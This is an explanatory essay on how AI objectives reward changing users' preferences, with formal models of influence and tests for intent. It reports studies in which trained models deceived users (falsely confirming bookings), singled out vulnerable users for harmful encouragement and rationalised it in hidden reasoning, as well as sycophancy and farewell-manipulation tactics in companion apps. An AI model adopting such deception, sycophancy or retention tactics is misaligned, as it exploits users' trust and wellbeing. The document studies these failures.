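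A designer can't avoid this problem by building a system that leaves preferences alone. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects decades of research in which people form preferences while choosing, using tools and answering questions. For example, patients favour a treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, though the odds are identical. If every interaction affects preferences in this way, the useful question about a training objective is which changes in the user it rewards.

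### A decision process with changing preferences

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put that question in mathematical form. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, in which a system repeatedly observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward from one fixed function. Their extension, the *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, has five parts:

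- *S* is the set of states of the outside world, such as the hour and the conversation so far.
- Θ (theta) is the set of *cognitive states* the person could be in. A single cognitive state, θ, covers whatever in the person affects her evaluations, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- *A* is the set of actions open to the system.
- *T* is the transition function. *T*(*s*ₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, θₜ, *a*ₜ) is the probability that the world and the person will be in states *s*ₜ₊₁ and θₜ₊₁ at the next step, given their states now and the action *a*ₜ.
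- *R* is a family of reward functions, one for each θ. *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁; θ) is the score that the person would give to a step if she were in cognitive state θ.

The transition function lets the system's action change the person as well as the world. The family of reward functions lets Nadia score the same message differently before and after she grows attached to the app. It also covers hypothetical cases, so Nadia can judge, while attached, how the app should treat her if she were unattached.

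A *policy*, π, is a rule for choosing actions, and the *horizon*, *H*, is the number of steps over which rewards count. With a single reward function, the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. When there are several reward functions, each θ gives its own total, so the best policy may depend on θ. Carroll and colleagues call the situation *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best for every θ. Someone then has to choose an objective, *U*, that scores whole histories of states and actions, and in doing so decides whose evaluations count.

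Carroll and colleagues argue that treating θ as one more part of the state, so that a single function covers everything, does not avoid the choice. In their view, it either leaves the choice open or makes it implicitly, usually by judging each moment by the preferences the person has at that moment.

A second objection is that a mood is not a preference. Someone who rates a reply generously because she has cheered up hasn't changed her values. This is true, but her thumbs-up doesn't show whether it reflects her mood or her values, so a reward model trained on such ratings learns moods, biases and mistaken beliefs along with preferences. Ratings shaped by mood are the central case for an app that influences moods.

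A claim that a system influenced someone needs a baseline for comparison. Carroll and colleagues use an *inaction policy*, under which the system does nothing at every step. The person's cognitive state still changes over time under this policy, and each course it could take has some probability. Another policy *influences* her if it changes those probabilities. An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every policy that scores best on it influences her.

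The definition does not require intention. A change that is a side effect of high scores counts, whether or not anything in the system represents the user's feelings. A verifier can therefore look for an influence incentive in an objective without determining what, if anything, the system is trying to do.

### Why attachment pays from the third night

The paper's main example concerns Bob, whom a recommender system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. The same numbers work for a companion app. Each night Nadia's app either does nothing special or sends a bonding message, say that it missed her and that nobody else understands her. After a bonding message she is attached the next night, and after a night without one she is unattached again. Her scores depend on her state when the app acts:

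| Nadia's state | App does nothing | App sends a bonding message |
|---|---|---|
| Unattached | +10 | −100 |
| Attached | −100 | +100 |

Suppose the app's objective is to maximise the sum of the scores Nadia gives at the time. She is unattached when she receives the first bonding message, and scores it −100. She is attached by the second, and scores it and every later message +100. Over the first three nights, the running totals are −100, 0 and +100, compared with +10, +20 and +30 if the app had done nothing. Inaction is ahead for the first two nights, but influence has the higher total from the third, and its lead then grows by 90 a night.

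A stronger objection from Nadia only delays the point at which influencing her yields more total reward, because the objection is a one-time penalty and the gain is steady. If the first message lowered the reward by 1,000 instead of 100, influence would yield more from the thirteenth night. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a person with two possible reward functions, in a setting with no chance events and no way back from the second function to the first. If the average reward she gives after the change is higher than the best average available without it, then over a long enough horizon every optimal policy changes her reward function.

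The unattached Nadia could not protect herself by objecting in proportion to the horizon, because the attached Nadia could raise her own scores in reply, and the two would go on answering each other's increases without end.

Most people will feel that the unattached Nadia should decide. Carroll and colleagues show that the scores can't be the reason by giving identical ones to Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her sofa. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired she dislikes the nudge (−100), but once energised she is glad of it (+100) and would want it again the next time she is tired. Many people now side with the influenced self, although some will still find the nudge paternalistic. No rule based only on the scores can favour both the unattached Nadia and the energised Diana. A verifier who has only ratings, however many and however honest, has the same problem and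 also needs to know what changed and how.

### Eight candidate objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table applies each of them to Nadia's app over three or more nights.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What the app does | How the objective fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment judges that moment | Makes her attached | Rewards moving her into states that give high scores |
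| Final reward | The person at the end judges everything | Makes her attached | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The person at the start judges everything | Leaves her alone if she starts unattached, keeps her attached if she starts attached | Locks in her starting state, and can still reward influence |
| Natural-shifts reward | The person as she would have become without the system | Leaves her alone | Gives up on helping her develop further, and can still reward influence |
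| Constrained real-time reward | As for real-time reward, but the system may not alter her natural development | Leaves her alone | Often permits little besides inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now judges the next step only | Leaves her alone while unattached, keeps her attached once attached | Permits quick forms of influence and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One cognitive state, chosen as the correct one | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to justify the choice |
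| ParetoUD | Every cognitive state she could reach has a veto | Leaves her alone | Often permits only inaction |

Constrained real-time reward protects Nadia by forbidding all influence, but a therapy app couldn't work under the same rule. In the paper's therapy case, Charlie starts using a chatbot while he endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought.

Under *initial reward*, the developer learns what Charlie approves of at the start, then trains the chatbot to maximise his approval by that standard over long conversations. Because his later preferences don't affect the reward, the chatbot should have no reason to tamper with them. But Charlie begins by endorsing the unhealthy thoughts, so the chatbot encourages them, even if he would have come to question them on his own. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Asking him again every few months may not help, because the chatbot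 has been reinforcing those thoughts and he is likely to endorse them again. Initial reward protects Nadia, who starts out well, but it is close to the worst choice for people who seek therapy because they want to change.

Serving the user's initial preferences does not reliably prevent influence either. In an example adapted from Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he would later score every step at −10.

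*Real-time reward* would let Charlie change, because each moment is judged by the preferences he has at that moment. A chatbot that collected a thumbs-up or thumbs-down after every message and optimised the total would come close to this objective. If challenging his thoughts made him happier and more generous with his ratings, a chatbot with a long enough horizon would challenge them. But it would also steer him towards any other state in which he rates generously, such as elation or dependence.

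In another of the paper's examples, a person in a normal state gives a reward of 5 when the system leaves him alone and 0 when it works on his mood. In the altered state he gives 25 and 20. He would rather be left alone in both states, but real-time reward favours altering him because he then gives more for everything. A mood score taken during an app session has the same weakness if the app can put its users in a generous mood.

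Under *final reward*, Charlie rates the whole conversation at the end. People often judge better in hindsight, and a patient may be grateful for a session that he hated at the time. But Charlie judges with whatever preferences the chatbot has given him by then. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant soothes her worries about her health because it has learned that this satisfies her more than constant encouragement to eat well. She ends up content with her fast food and sincerely approves of what the assistant did. In the companion example, final reward favours attachment after a single night, because the attached Nadia scores the message that attached her at +100 and the unattached Nadia's −100 is not counted.

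Ordinary RLHF resembles final reward if we think of the rater's view as shifting while she reads a reply, and myopic reward if we treat the whole reply as a single step. Carroll and colleagues stress that both comparisons are loose. Real training sets mix ratings from many people in many states, and there is little reason to expect an accidental mixture to balance them correctly.

Changing the horizon does not solve the problem either. A system that plans only one reply ahead can't carry out a slow plan to isolate Nadia, and it can't make up later for a message she dislikes. But it can still use tricks that, like clickbait, work immediately. A longer horizon takes into account that users disappointed by clickbait click less later, which is partly why YouTube explored longer horizons. But it also makes slower strategies possible, such as building a habit.

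A company's assurance that its model plans only one reply ahead is also weaker than it sounds. Suppose the company picks each reply for its predicted effect on whether the user will still be subscribed in three months, and keeps retraining the predictor on the results. Carroll and colleagues show that this procedure converges on the same behaviour as long-horizon planning if the predictions are accurate enough. A verifier should therefore ask what the company is predicting, as well as how far ahead the model plans.

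### Unambiguous desirability

Carroll and colleagues proposed ParetoUD. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if, for every θ the person could reach, its expected total as scored by that θ is at least as high as the total for inaction. The "Pareto" part then discards any such policy if another unambiguously desirable policy scores higher under at least one θ and no lower under any. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew had proposed a similar rule for nudges, that people should agree both before and after the nudge that it is good for them.

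Some emotional interventions would pass easily. A man having a panic attack wants it to stop, and is glad afterwards that it did. In the paper's example, Taylor can't decide between becoming a cook and a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is better, but they and the present Taylor all prefer either one to staying stuck, so an assistant may encourage either.

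Nadia's companion has no such room. Over three nights, the unattached Nadia scores inaction at +30 and a single bonding message at −80, so she vetoes the message. The attached Nadia scores three nights of inaction at −300, but she can't veto it, because the rule compares each policy with inaction, and inaction can't score worse than itself. Similarly, the tired Diana vetoes the nudge to exercise. The rule therefore favors the status quo, and nobody has argued that it should.

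The veto is also odd because it belongs to every state that some policy could produce, including states nobody would want to be in. If an app could make Nadia crave constant flattery, the version of her with that craving would have a veto over whether the app may help her call her friend. The more ways a system can change people, the fewer improvements the rule is likely to allow.

Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is very cautious, and suggest that if only inaction passes, people might reconsider whether to build the system. Kanwal and Tran find this unsatisfactory because systems that shape their users are already everywhere. They would let a system pursue its best estimate of a person's wellbeing within limits on how it may change her. For one limit, *inner coherence*, they divide preferences into layers (short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values), add up how far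 the layers conflict over the whole interaction, and rule out policies whose total exceeds a set tolerance. Another, *reflective endorsement*, caps how much the person may regret the whole course of events when she looks back at the end.

These limits permit more than ParetoUD, but they bring back some of the earlier problems. The person who looks back is the person the system has produced, just as under final reward. Coherence doesn't correct for this, because a Nadia who has stopped wanting friends, and no longer thinks of herself as someone who has them, is still coherent. Kanwal and Tran also want influence to be grounded in true beliefs and bounded against manipulation, and those two requirements would have to provide most of the protection. Their model also separates what the trained system says from how designers present it, which a verifier could use now to avoid attributing a change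 in Nadia to the language model when a nightly notification caused it.

### Whether doing nothing is possible

The definitions of influence, influence incentives and unambiguous desirability all refer to inaction, but it isn't obvious what inaction would be for a chatbot. If Nadia types that she is upset and the app stays silent, the silence will probably affect her. Giving a bland reply or referring her to a helpline is an action.

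In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the inactive choice, which they admit is somewhat arbitrary. Researchers who study how social media algorithms amplify content have tried several baselines, including posts in chronological order, random recommendations, a rival algorithm and no platform. Whether an app looks harmful can depend on which baseline is used.

The example also makes stopping look too easy, because Nadia is back to normal after one quiet night. The users who protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o did not recover that quickly. Once a user is attached, "inaction" could mean either that the app stops responding tonight or that she never installed it, and her life would be very different in each case. A company that wants to keep its users will prefer the first comparison, because it makes stopping look cruel.

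The problem is less severe for a product as a whole than for a single reply. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned some people to deactivate Facebook before the 2018 US elections. Those people followed the news less, became less polarised and reported higher wellbeing. The experiment defined "no platform" as deactivating an existing account, so this baseline applies only to people who already had one. For a single reply, the practical approach is to name the alternative, which the claim being verified must specify anyway, and to accept that a finding of influence holds only relative to that alternative.

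### Training on simulated users

In late 2024, a team that included two of the same researchers, Micah Carroll and Anca Dragan, tested whether the incentive would show up in practice (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its maker had already trained for safety, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks from other language models playing the users.

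In the therapy setting, users described a temptation, such as drugs, theft or violence, and rated replies highly when they supported it. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging users to give in. When the tool for booking a user's ticket failed, the model learned to reply that the booking had gone through.

A model that rewards everyone's worst impulses is fairly easy to catch, so the researchers made most of the therapy users sensible. Only 2% still rewarded harmful encouragement, and their descriptions implied that they were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to give those users harmful encouragement and treat the other 98% properly, so the damage would barely show in an average over all users. It did this even when the descriptions left out the gullibility, as long as something else distinguished the group.

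Mixing standard safety examples into the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the data. Having another model filter out harmful conversations helped more, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped lying about bookings and started talking users out of travelling instead. Public tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no change after the harmful training. In the 2% case the trained model scored the same as the original, and after the ineffective safety training some models scored better. When the researchers let the model reason in a hidden scratchpad, it nearly always justified the harmful reply by appealing to the user's wellbeing.

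These results show what such training can do, but not how often it does so. No real person took part, and the researchers built the exploitable feedback into their simulated users. The models were small even for 2024, and the largest had 27 billion parameters.

The therapy conversations also lasted only one turn, so the model mostly exploited what users already approved of and had little chance to change it. A second advice setting comes closer to a full influence incentive, because the model talked undecided users into harmful acts, such as starting to smoke. Users who went ahead enjoyed the experience and rated the rest of the conversation higher, which rewarded the model for persuading them. Williams and colleagues concede that this setting was unrealistic. They also tried conversations of up to ten turns, where slower influence might have appeared, but training was too unstable to show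 it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Five months later, a similar signal contributed to problems in a product with 500 million weekly users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

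The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also made several other changes, including to how the model used memory and fresh data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable replies. Because OpenAI made the changes at the same time, the episode can't show how much the ratings contributed.

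Verifiers can learn more from the review before the release. OpenAI's automatic tests looked good, and the small group of users who compared the update with the earlier version seemed to like it. None of the tests that could have delayed the release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. The model had been trained partly on approval, so checking whether users approved of it could hardly reveal the flaws in approval as a measure. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, even when the comparison tests look good.

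In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback, and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that users come to resent, but it does nothing about attachment, because an attached user is also satisfied in the long term. The version of GPT-4o whose removal caused such grief that August was the one left after OpenAI rolled back the sycophantic update.

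The April episode shows that people approved of replies a more careful observer would rate lower. It doesn't show that the model had changed their preferences, because they may have liked agreement all along, and a few days of use is too short to tell. The same caution applies to later evidence from ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to check 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that a reply could distort a user's beliefs, take over her value judgements or lead her to act against her own values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted belief, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, though rates were higher for subjects such as relationships.

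In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe signs got a thumbs-up more often than the rest. A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies also sometimes scored such replies above alternatives. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people may simply like to defer, and they mostly measured the potential for harm. But some users sent personal messages that Claude had drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". A rating given when the draft appeared would have missed this regret.

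## Manipulation and the testing of intent

The users who regretted sending Claude's drafts had a complaint about both how they came to send them and what happened next. Whether Claude had manipulated them is a further question. *Manipulation* is roughly influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement. Philosophers dispute the exact definition, including whether manipulation must be intentional.

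### Support, persuasion, nudging and manipulation

Suppose Nadia can't decide whether to call her friend tomorrow. If the app replies that quarrels with close friends hurt, it is offering emotional support, because it responds to her feelings without pushing her towards either choice. If it reminds her that the friend apologised first last time, it is using persuasion, because it gives her a reason she can weigh for herself. If it shows her a large button for planning the call above a small one for continuing the chat, it is using a *nudge*, which steers people by arranging their options without removing any or changing the incentives. If it tells her, without evidence, that her friend has probably stopped thinking about her, and does so because lonely users stay longer, most people would call that manipulation.

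*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes persuasion, coercion and manipulation largely by what the person knows. An influence is persuasion if she is aware of it and meaningfully assents, and coercion if she is aware of it and doesn't. Coercion leaves her judgement intact but gives her only one acceptable choice, as when an app threatens to delete a year of conversations if she logs off. Manipulation typically involves influence she is unaware of. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) similarly defines manipulation by an AI system as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from her.

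Real cases are harder to classify. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body tell most smokers nothing new, yet few people call them manipulative. Switching organ donation from opt-in to opt-out relies on people's inertia, and is arguably manipulation in a good cause. People can also manipulate others with true statements, for example by describing recent plane crashes to keep a friend from flying.

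Emotional support is especially hard to tell apart from manipulation because a companion app's manipulative messages often look supportive. "I'm here for you" comforts a user whether the app sends it in response to her distress or to prolong the session, so the wording alone isn't enough to distinguish the two.

### Four criteria, applied to one message

Carroll and colleagues find that existing definitions of manipulation draw on four criteria: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. Each is difficult to measure, and the researchers don't settle on a definition. The criteria can be applied to a single message. When Nadia types at 11:40 p.m. that she is going to bed, the app replies, "Before you go, I noticed something about your friend," and she stays another nine minutes.

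The app had an *incentive* to send this message if such messages earned it more reward in training. A *causal influence diagram* helps a verifier check whether they did. It shows the system's decisions, the parts of the world they affect and the quantity that training maximises, with arrows from causes to effects. If the reward depends on session length, arrows run from the message to Nadia's curiosity, from her curiosity to the extra minutes, and from the minutes to the reward. If the reward comes from a clinician who grades the advice and ignores the length, the last arrow disappears. Like the influence incentives of the previous section, the diagram concerns what training rewards, which may differ from what the app learned. An app can fail to learn to send such messages even when they are rewarded, or learn to send them without any reward by imitating novels in which people say such things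 to someone who is about to leave.

*Intent* is meant to distinguish habitual behaviour from accidents. Carroll and colleagues attribute it to a system that can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They add that this neither implies that the system has a mind nor excuses its designers. If the app sent the line once in ten thousand goodbyes while trying out replies at random, it would be odd to call the app manipulative, even if the line was covert, harmful and well rewarded. But chance is a poor explanation if the app sends the line to most people who try to leave.

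*Covertness* is a matter of degree. Nadia can see that the app has invited her to stay, but she may not know that it sends such invitations because they work. It is unclear how much she would have to know before the influence stopped being covert. She might understand how the app picks its replies but not how the company trained it. Asking her doesn't settle this, because people misjudge how systems work and tend to say yes when a researcher asks whether a system changed them. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a commentary on the draft law, accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it sometimes backfires. An app that begs Nadia not to leave hides very little but may still get her to stay.

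Carroll and colleagues discuss one definition of *harm* under which an action is harmful if the person would have been better off overall without it. By this definition, the message harmed Nadia slightly if its only effect was to make her lose sleep, and helped her if the remark about her friend was useful. Some researchers avoid this judgement by treating all intentional influence as manipulation, whether or not it is harmful. But then a program that orders maths exercises so that pupils learn faster is manipulating them, and so is any therapy app that works as intended.

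For a single late-night message, the incentive may be clear, but whether the message is covert is debatable and the harm is tiny. Much of the case against the app therefore depends on intent.

### Whose intent

An *intent check* tests what a system, or the organisation behind it, is aiming at when it influences a user. For Nadia's app, a verifier could examine the company, the training objective or the trained model, and may not find the same aim in all three.

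Evidence of a company's intent can be found in its product plans, its written instructions to the model and the metrics its managers use to judge a release. But a company can be at fault without having planned to manipulate anyone. Carroll and colleagues cite Baron's view that a manipulator needs only an aim and recklessness about how to achieve it. A company that sets a target for minutes of use and never reads what its app sends to people who are leaving fits that description well.

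The training objective is easier to inspect, but it doesn't determine what the model learns. In the video game CoinRun, the player has to collect a coin, which is normally at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin elsewhere, a program trained on the normal levels ignored it and kept running to the right. It had learned to reach the end of the level, although its training had rewarded collecting the coin. Similarly, a support app trained on transcripts of good therapy, in which sessions last the full hour, might learn to keep people talking, even though nobody rewarded it for longer conversations.

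A verifier therefore also needs to examine the model's behaviour. Carroll and colleagues observed in 2023 that there was no consensus on how to do this, but pointed to a formal definition of intention as one promising approach.

### A definition of intention

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the idea that a person intends an outcome of an action if they would not have performed the action had it made no difference to that outcome. They assume that the agent maximises expected *utility*, a number for how good each result is by the agent's own standard, and then define what it means to intend to affect something.

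Let *a* be the action the agent took, and *u* its utility. Let *O* be the outcomes in question, such as the length of Nadia's session. Let REF(*a*) be a *reference set* of other actions that the agent could have taken. The agent intends to affect *O* by doing *a* if some set of outcomes *O*′, which includes *O*, meets two conditions:

1. E[*u*(*a*)] ≤ E[*u*(*a*′, with *O*′ as it would be under *a*)] for at least one *a*′ in REF(*a*). In words, if the outcomes in *O*′ were going to turn out the same way regardless, some other action would be at least as good.
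2. No smaller set within *O*′ is enough to make condition 1 true.

For a chatbot, this becomes a counterfactual test. Would the system still choose this message if it did not lengthen the session?

This example uses invented numbers to apply the test to two apps that send Nadia the same opening words. The first, an engagement app, scores one point for each extra minute and one for each star in her rating. The second, a coaching app, scores only how well her phone call goes, out of ten. Her friend's mother has an operation in the morning, so the coaching app is about to suggest calling in the evening.

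| App | Message | Score | Score if she stays nine minutes either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement app | "Before you go…" | 9 + 3 = 12 | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| Engagement app | Plain goodnight | 1 + 5 = 6 | 9 + 5 = 14 |
| Coaching app | "Before you go…" | 8 | 8 |
| Coaching app | Plain goodnight | 5 | 5 |

The engagement app and the coaching app both send Nadia the message "Before you go…", and in both cases it keeps her up nine extra minutes. If she were certain to stay up those nine minutes whatever message she got, the engagement app would do better with a plain goodnight, so it was sending the message to lengthen the session. The coaching app would still send the same message, so the extra minutes were a side effect.

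By this test, an app can harm a user without intending to. Suppose Nadia lost some sleep because of the nine minutes. If she were going to lose that sleep anyway, the engagement app would still score 12 for its message and 6 for a goodnight, so it would still send the message. It therefore didn't intend her to lose sleep. Lawyers call intention in this narrow sense *direct intent*, and distinguish it from *indirect intent*, which also covers the nearly certain side effects of what someone is trying to do. A company could truthfully say that its app never intends to hurt anyone, but a verifier would learn very little from the statement.

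The test uses the larger set *O*′ because an agent can have several reasons for the same action. Suppose an app's parting message earns 4 points for extra minutes and 4 for selling a subscription, while a plain goodnight earns 3 for a better rating. If the extra minutes were guaranteed whichever message the app sent, the goodnight would be worth 7, still less than the parting message's 8. The same is true if only the sale were guaranteed, so a verifier who checked one motive at a time would clear the app of both. If both were guaranteed, the goodnight would be worth 11, which shows that the app intended both.

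The choice of reference set can also change the verdict. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both effects if the alternative is not working, but only to impress her if the alternative is another job at the same pay. Similarly, suppose a company compares its "Before you go…" message only with a different teaser that also holds Nadia for nine minutes but earns two stars, a score of 11. Fixing the minutes doesn't change the comparison, so the app appears not to intend a longer session. A verifier should therefore insist that the set include a plain goodnight.

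Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, correct a flaw in how Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner move from intending to affect something to intending a particular result. The best outcome for an app rewarded by the minute might be that Nadia falls asleep with it open. Under the earlier definition, the app could count as intending this even though it cannot cause it. Ward and colleagues restrict intention to outcomes that the agent's decision causes, according to the agent's own model of the world. They also show that an intended outcome must lie on a path from the decision to the agent's utility. A verifier looks for the same pattern in a causal influence diagram when checking for an incentive.

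### Running the test on a chatbot

A verifier seldom knows an app's scores, and a language model may not have anything that closely corresponds to scores. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version of their definition, in which the verifier guarantees the outcome and checks whether the system then acts differently. They prove that this version gives the same answer as the one based on scores if the system always does what is best for its goal, however its circumstances change, and switches behaviour only for a strictly better result. They think GPT-4, the OpenAI model they tested, came close enough to meeting these conditions for the test to be useful.

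In one trial, a user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 answered the question about aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get him medical attention. In another trial, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It gave hints about yellow fruit and stopped once the user mentioned a banana, but gave more hints when the user mentioned an apple instead.

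A third trial shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had been trying to teach him to make explosives. The added sentence was meant only to guarantee one outcome, that he knew how to make C-4, but it more likely alerted the model to what it was translating. Ward and colleagues also consider that mentioning C-4 may have shifted the model's balance between being helpful and being harmless.

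The same could happen with Nadia's app. If a verifier adds a line saying that she will stay for nine more minutes whatever happens, the line also implies that she isn't really going to bed. Even an app that serves her interests might then drop its goodnight and keep talking, and that change would not be a sign of manipulation. The verifier should compare many replies with and without the line, look at the direction of the change, and add irrelevant facts to see how much the replies vary anyway.

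The test can also clear an app that deserves blame. Suppose that training on session length has given the model a fixed habit of saying "Before you go…", but the model doesn't keep track of minutes. Telling it that the extra minutes are guaranteed won't break the habit, so the test finds no intention. The counterfactual then has to change the training. The developer could retrain a copy of the model without session length in the reward and see whether the habit disappears. Testing the company's intent means asking whether its managers would have kept the message if their own trials had shown no effect on session length. An app could pass any one of these tests and fail the others.

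### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

The late-night message to Nadia is invented, but real companion apps send similar ones. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of conversations, between 11% and 23% contained a farewell, and in long conversations the share could exceed half. Goodbyes therefore give companies a convenient signal for when to try to keep users in the app.

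The researchers then audited six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the app and then said it was leaving. Two coders classified 200 replies from each app. On average, 37.4% of the replies from five of the apps were manipulative (13.5% for Chai, 26.5% for Character.ai, 31% for Replika, 57% for Talkie and 59% for PolyBuzz). Flourish, a wellness app, sent no manipulative replies.

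The coders sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics:

| Tactic | What the reply does | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 34.2% |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving hurts the chatbot | 21.1% |
| Pressure to respond | Presses the user with questions | 19.8% |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something worth staying for | 15.5% |
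| Restraint | Describes holding the user back, or forbids leaving | 13.4% |
| Ignoring the exit | Carries on as if the user had not said goodbye | 3.2% |

To find out whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with a companion chatbot for fifteen minutes and then say goodbye. Participants who got a polite farewell stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.2 messages on average. Those who got a teaser, "before you go, I want to say one more thing", stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6. The other four tactics kept people for 42 to 63 seconds on average. Enjoyment didn't explain the difference. Curiosity explained much of the teaser's effect, while anger led people to write more after every tactic, often to tell the chatbot off. Three-quarters of the participants who kept chatting repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely.

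In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the teaser was just as effective after five minutes of chat as after fifteen. It worked without a long relationship, although fifteen minutes is a short time to test the effect of attachment.

In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a user's goodbye and the chatbot's reply, then rated the company. They judged every tactic more manipulative than a neutral reply. On a 100-point scale, their wish to stop using the app was 46 after the neutral reply and 74 after a reply in which the chatbot grabbed the user's arm. After the teaser it was 43, no different from the neutral reply within the margin of error. The teaser was the most effective tactic and did the company the least harm, so complaints and cancellations are unlikely to make companies stop using it. People also recognised the teaser as manipulative, so it is hard to argue that manipulation must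 be covert.

The study provides good evidence about incentive and immediate effect, but weaker evidence about harm and intent. The extra time was at most about 80 seconds, and nobody measured how participants felt the next day. The researchers classified replies by content, so they would have counted the coaching app's useful reminder along with the engagement app's bait. On three of the apps, they talked to popular characters picked at random. Users create the characters on at least one of these apps, Character.ai, so a possessive reply there could have come from a user's script for a jealous boyfriend. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the tactics come from training, developers' instructions or something else, and whether designers know how common they are. Flourish shows that an app can do without the tactics, but it differs from the other apps in too many ways to show why.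 Someone would have to run the counterfactual tests inside the companies to find out.

### Showing users the reasons

Outsiders usually can't run those tests, so it would help if an app could show its users why it replied as it did. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) proposes separating supportive content from suggestive content and exposing the system's intent, with an option for users to view its reasoning. Nadia would then see "That sounds like a painful evening" labelled as support and "Tell me more about her" labelled as a suggestion, perhaps with a note on why the app made it.

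Separating suggestions from sympathy would help a verifier, who could count how many suggestions lead to the phone call and how many to more chatting. But some remarks are both, such as "You deserve better friends than that," which sounds supportive and also suggests what to do about the friend. A company that had to label its suggestions would have a reason to phrase more of them as sympathy.

Their proposal came out of a study with 20 participants, aged 20 to 29, whom the researchers recruited through their own networks. Each participant texted a chatbot called Day over several weeks. An AI model then used the conversations to fill in a questionnaire about the participant's values. Its answers were within one point of the participant's own, on a six-point scale, 64% of the time. Participants also saw two charts of their values, one based on their own answers and one on the AI's, without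 knowing which was which. Of the 20, 15 preferred the chart based on their own answers.

Those five cases don't show that the AI knew people better than they knew themselves. One participant had misread some survey questions, and another said that as a Korean she tended to pick answers in the middle. With so few participants, the share could easily have been quite different in another group.

In the study by Yun and colleagues, participants read the AI's reasoning. One had said that his country's stability was important to him, but the AI inferred that he didn't care because the subject had never come up in the chats. After reading this, he began to agree with it. Others noticed that they could be persuaded by fluent explanations. An app's explanation is therefore a further influence on the user, and it may be persuasive. Yun and colleagues add that even participants who could see the reasoning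 had no way to judge whether it served their interests or a hidden objective, although the study had no hidden objective. They call the danger "weaponized empathy", a show of understanding that an app uses to steer people.

*AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (Yun, Taranova and colleagues, 2026) reports a related study with the same chatbot, Day, in which 11 of 22 participants felt that it had its own agenda. Seeing Day's programmed strategies empowered some participants and disenchanted others, so the paper recommends showing the chatbot's reasoning only when users ask for it. This seems sensible for casual users, but it gives the least protection to people who are too attached to the app to look.

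A more basic difficulty is that an app's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its behaviour. The same training shapes a model's explanations and its other messages. If users approve of caring explanations, training on approval will produce them, regardless of why the model sent the original message. Williams and colleagues' models usually justified their harmful replies by appealing to the user's wellbeing. If Nadia's app displayed such reasoning, it would wrongly reassure her.

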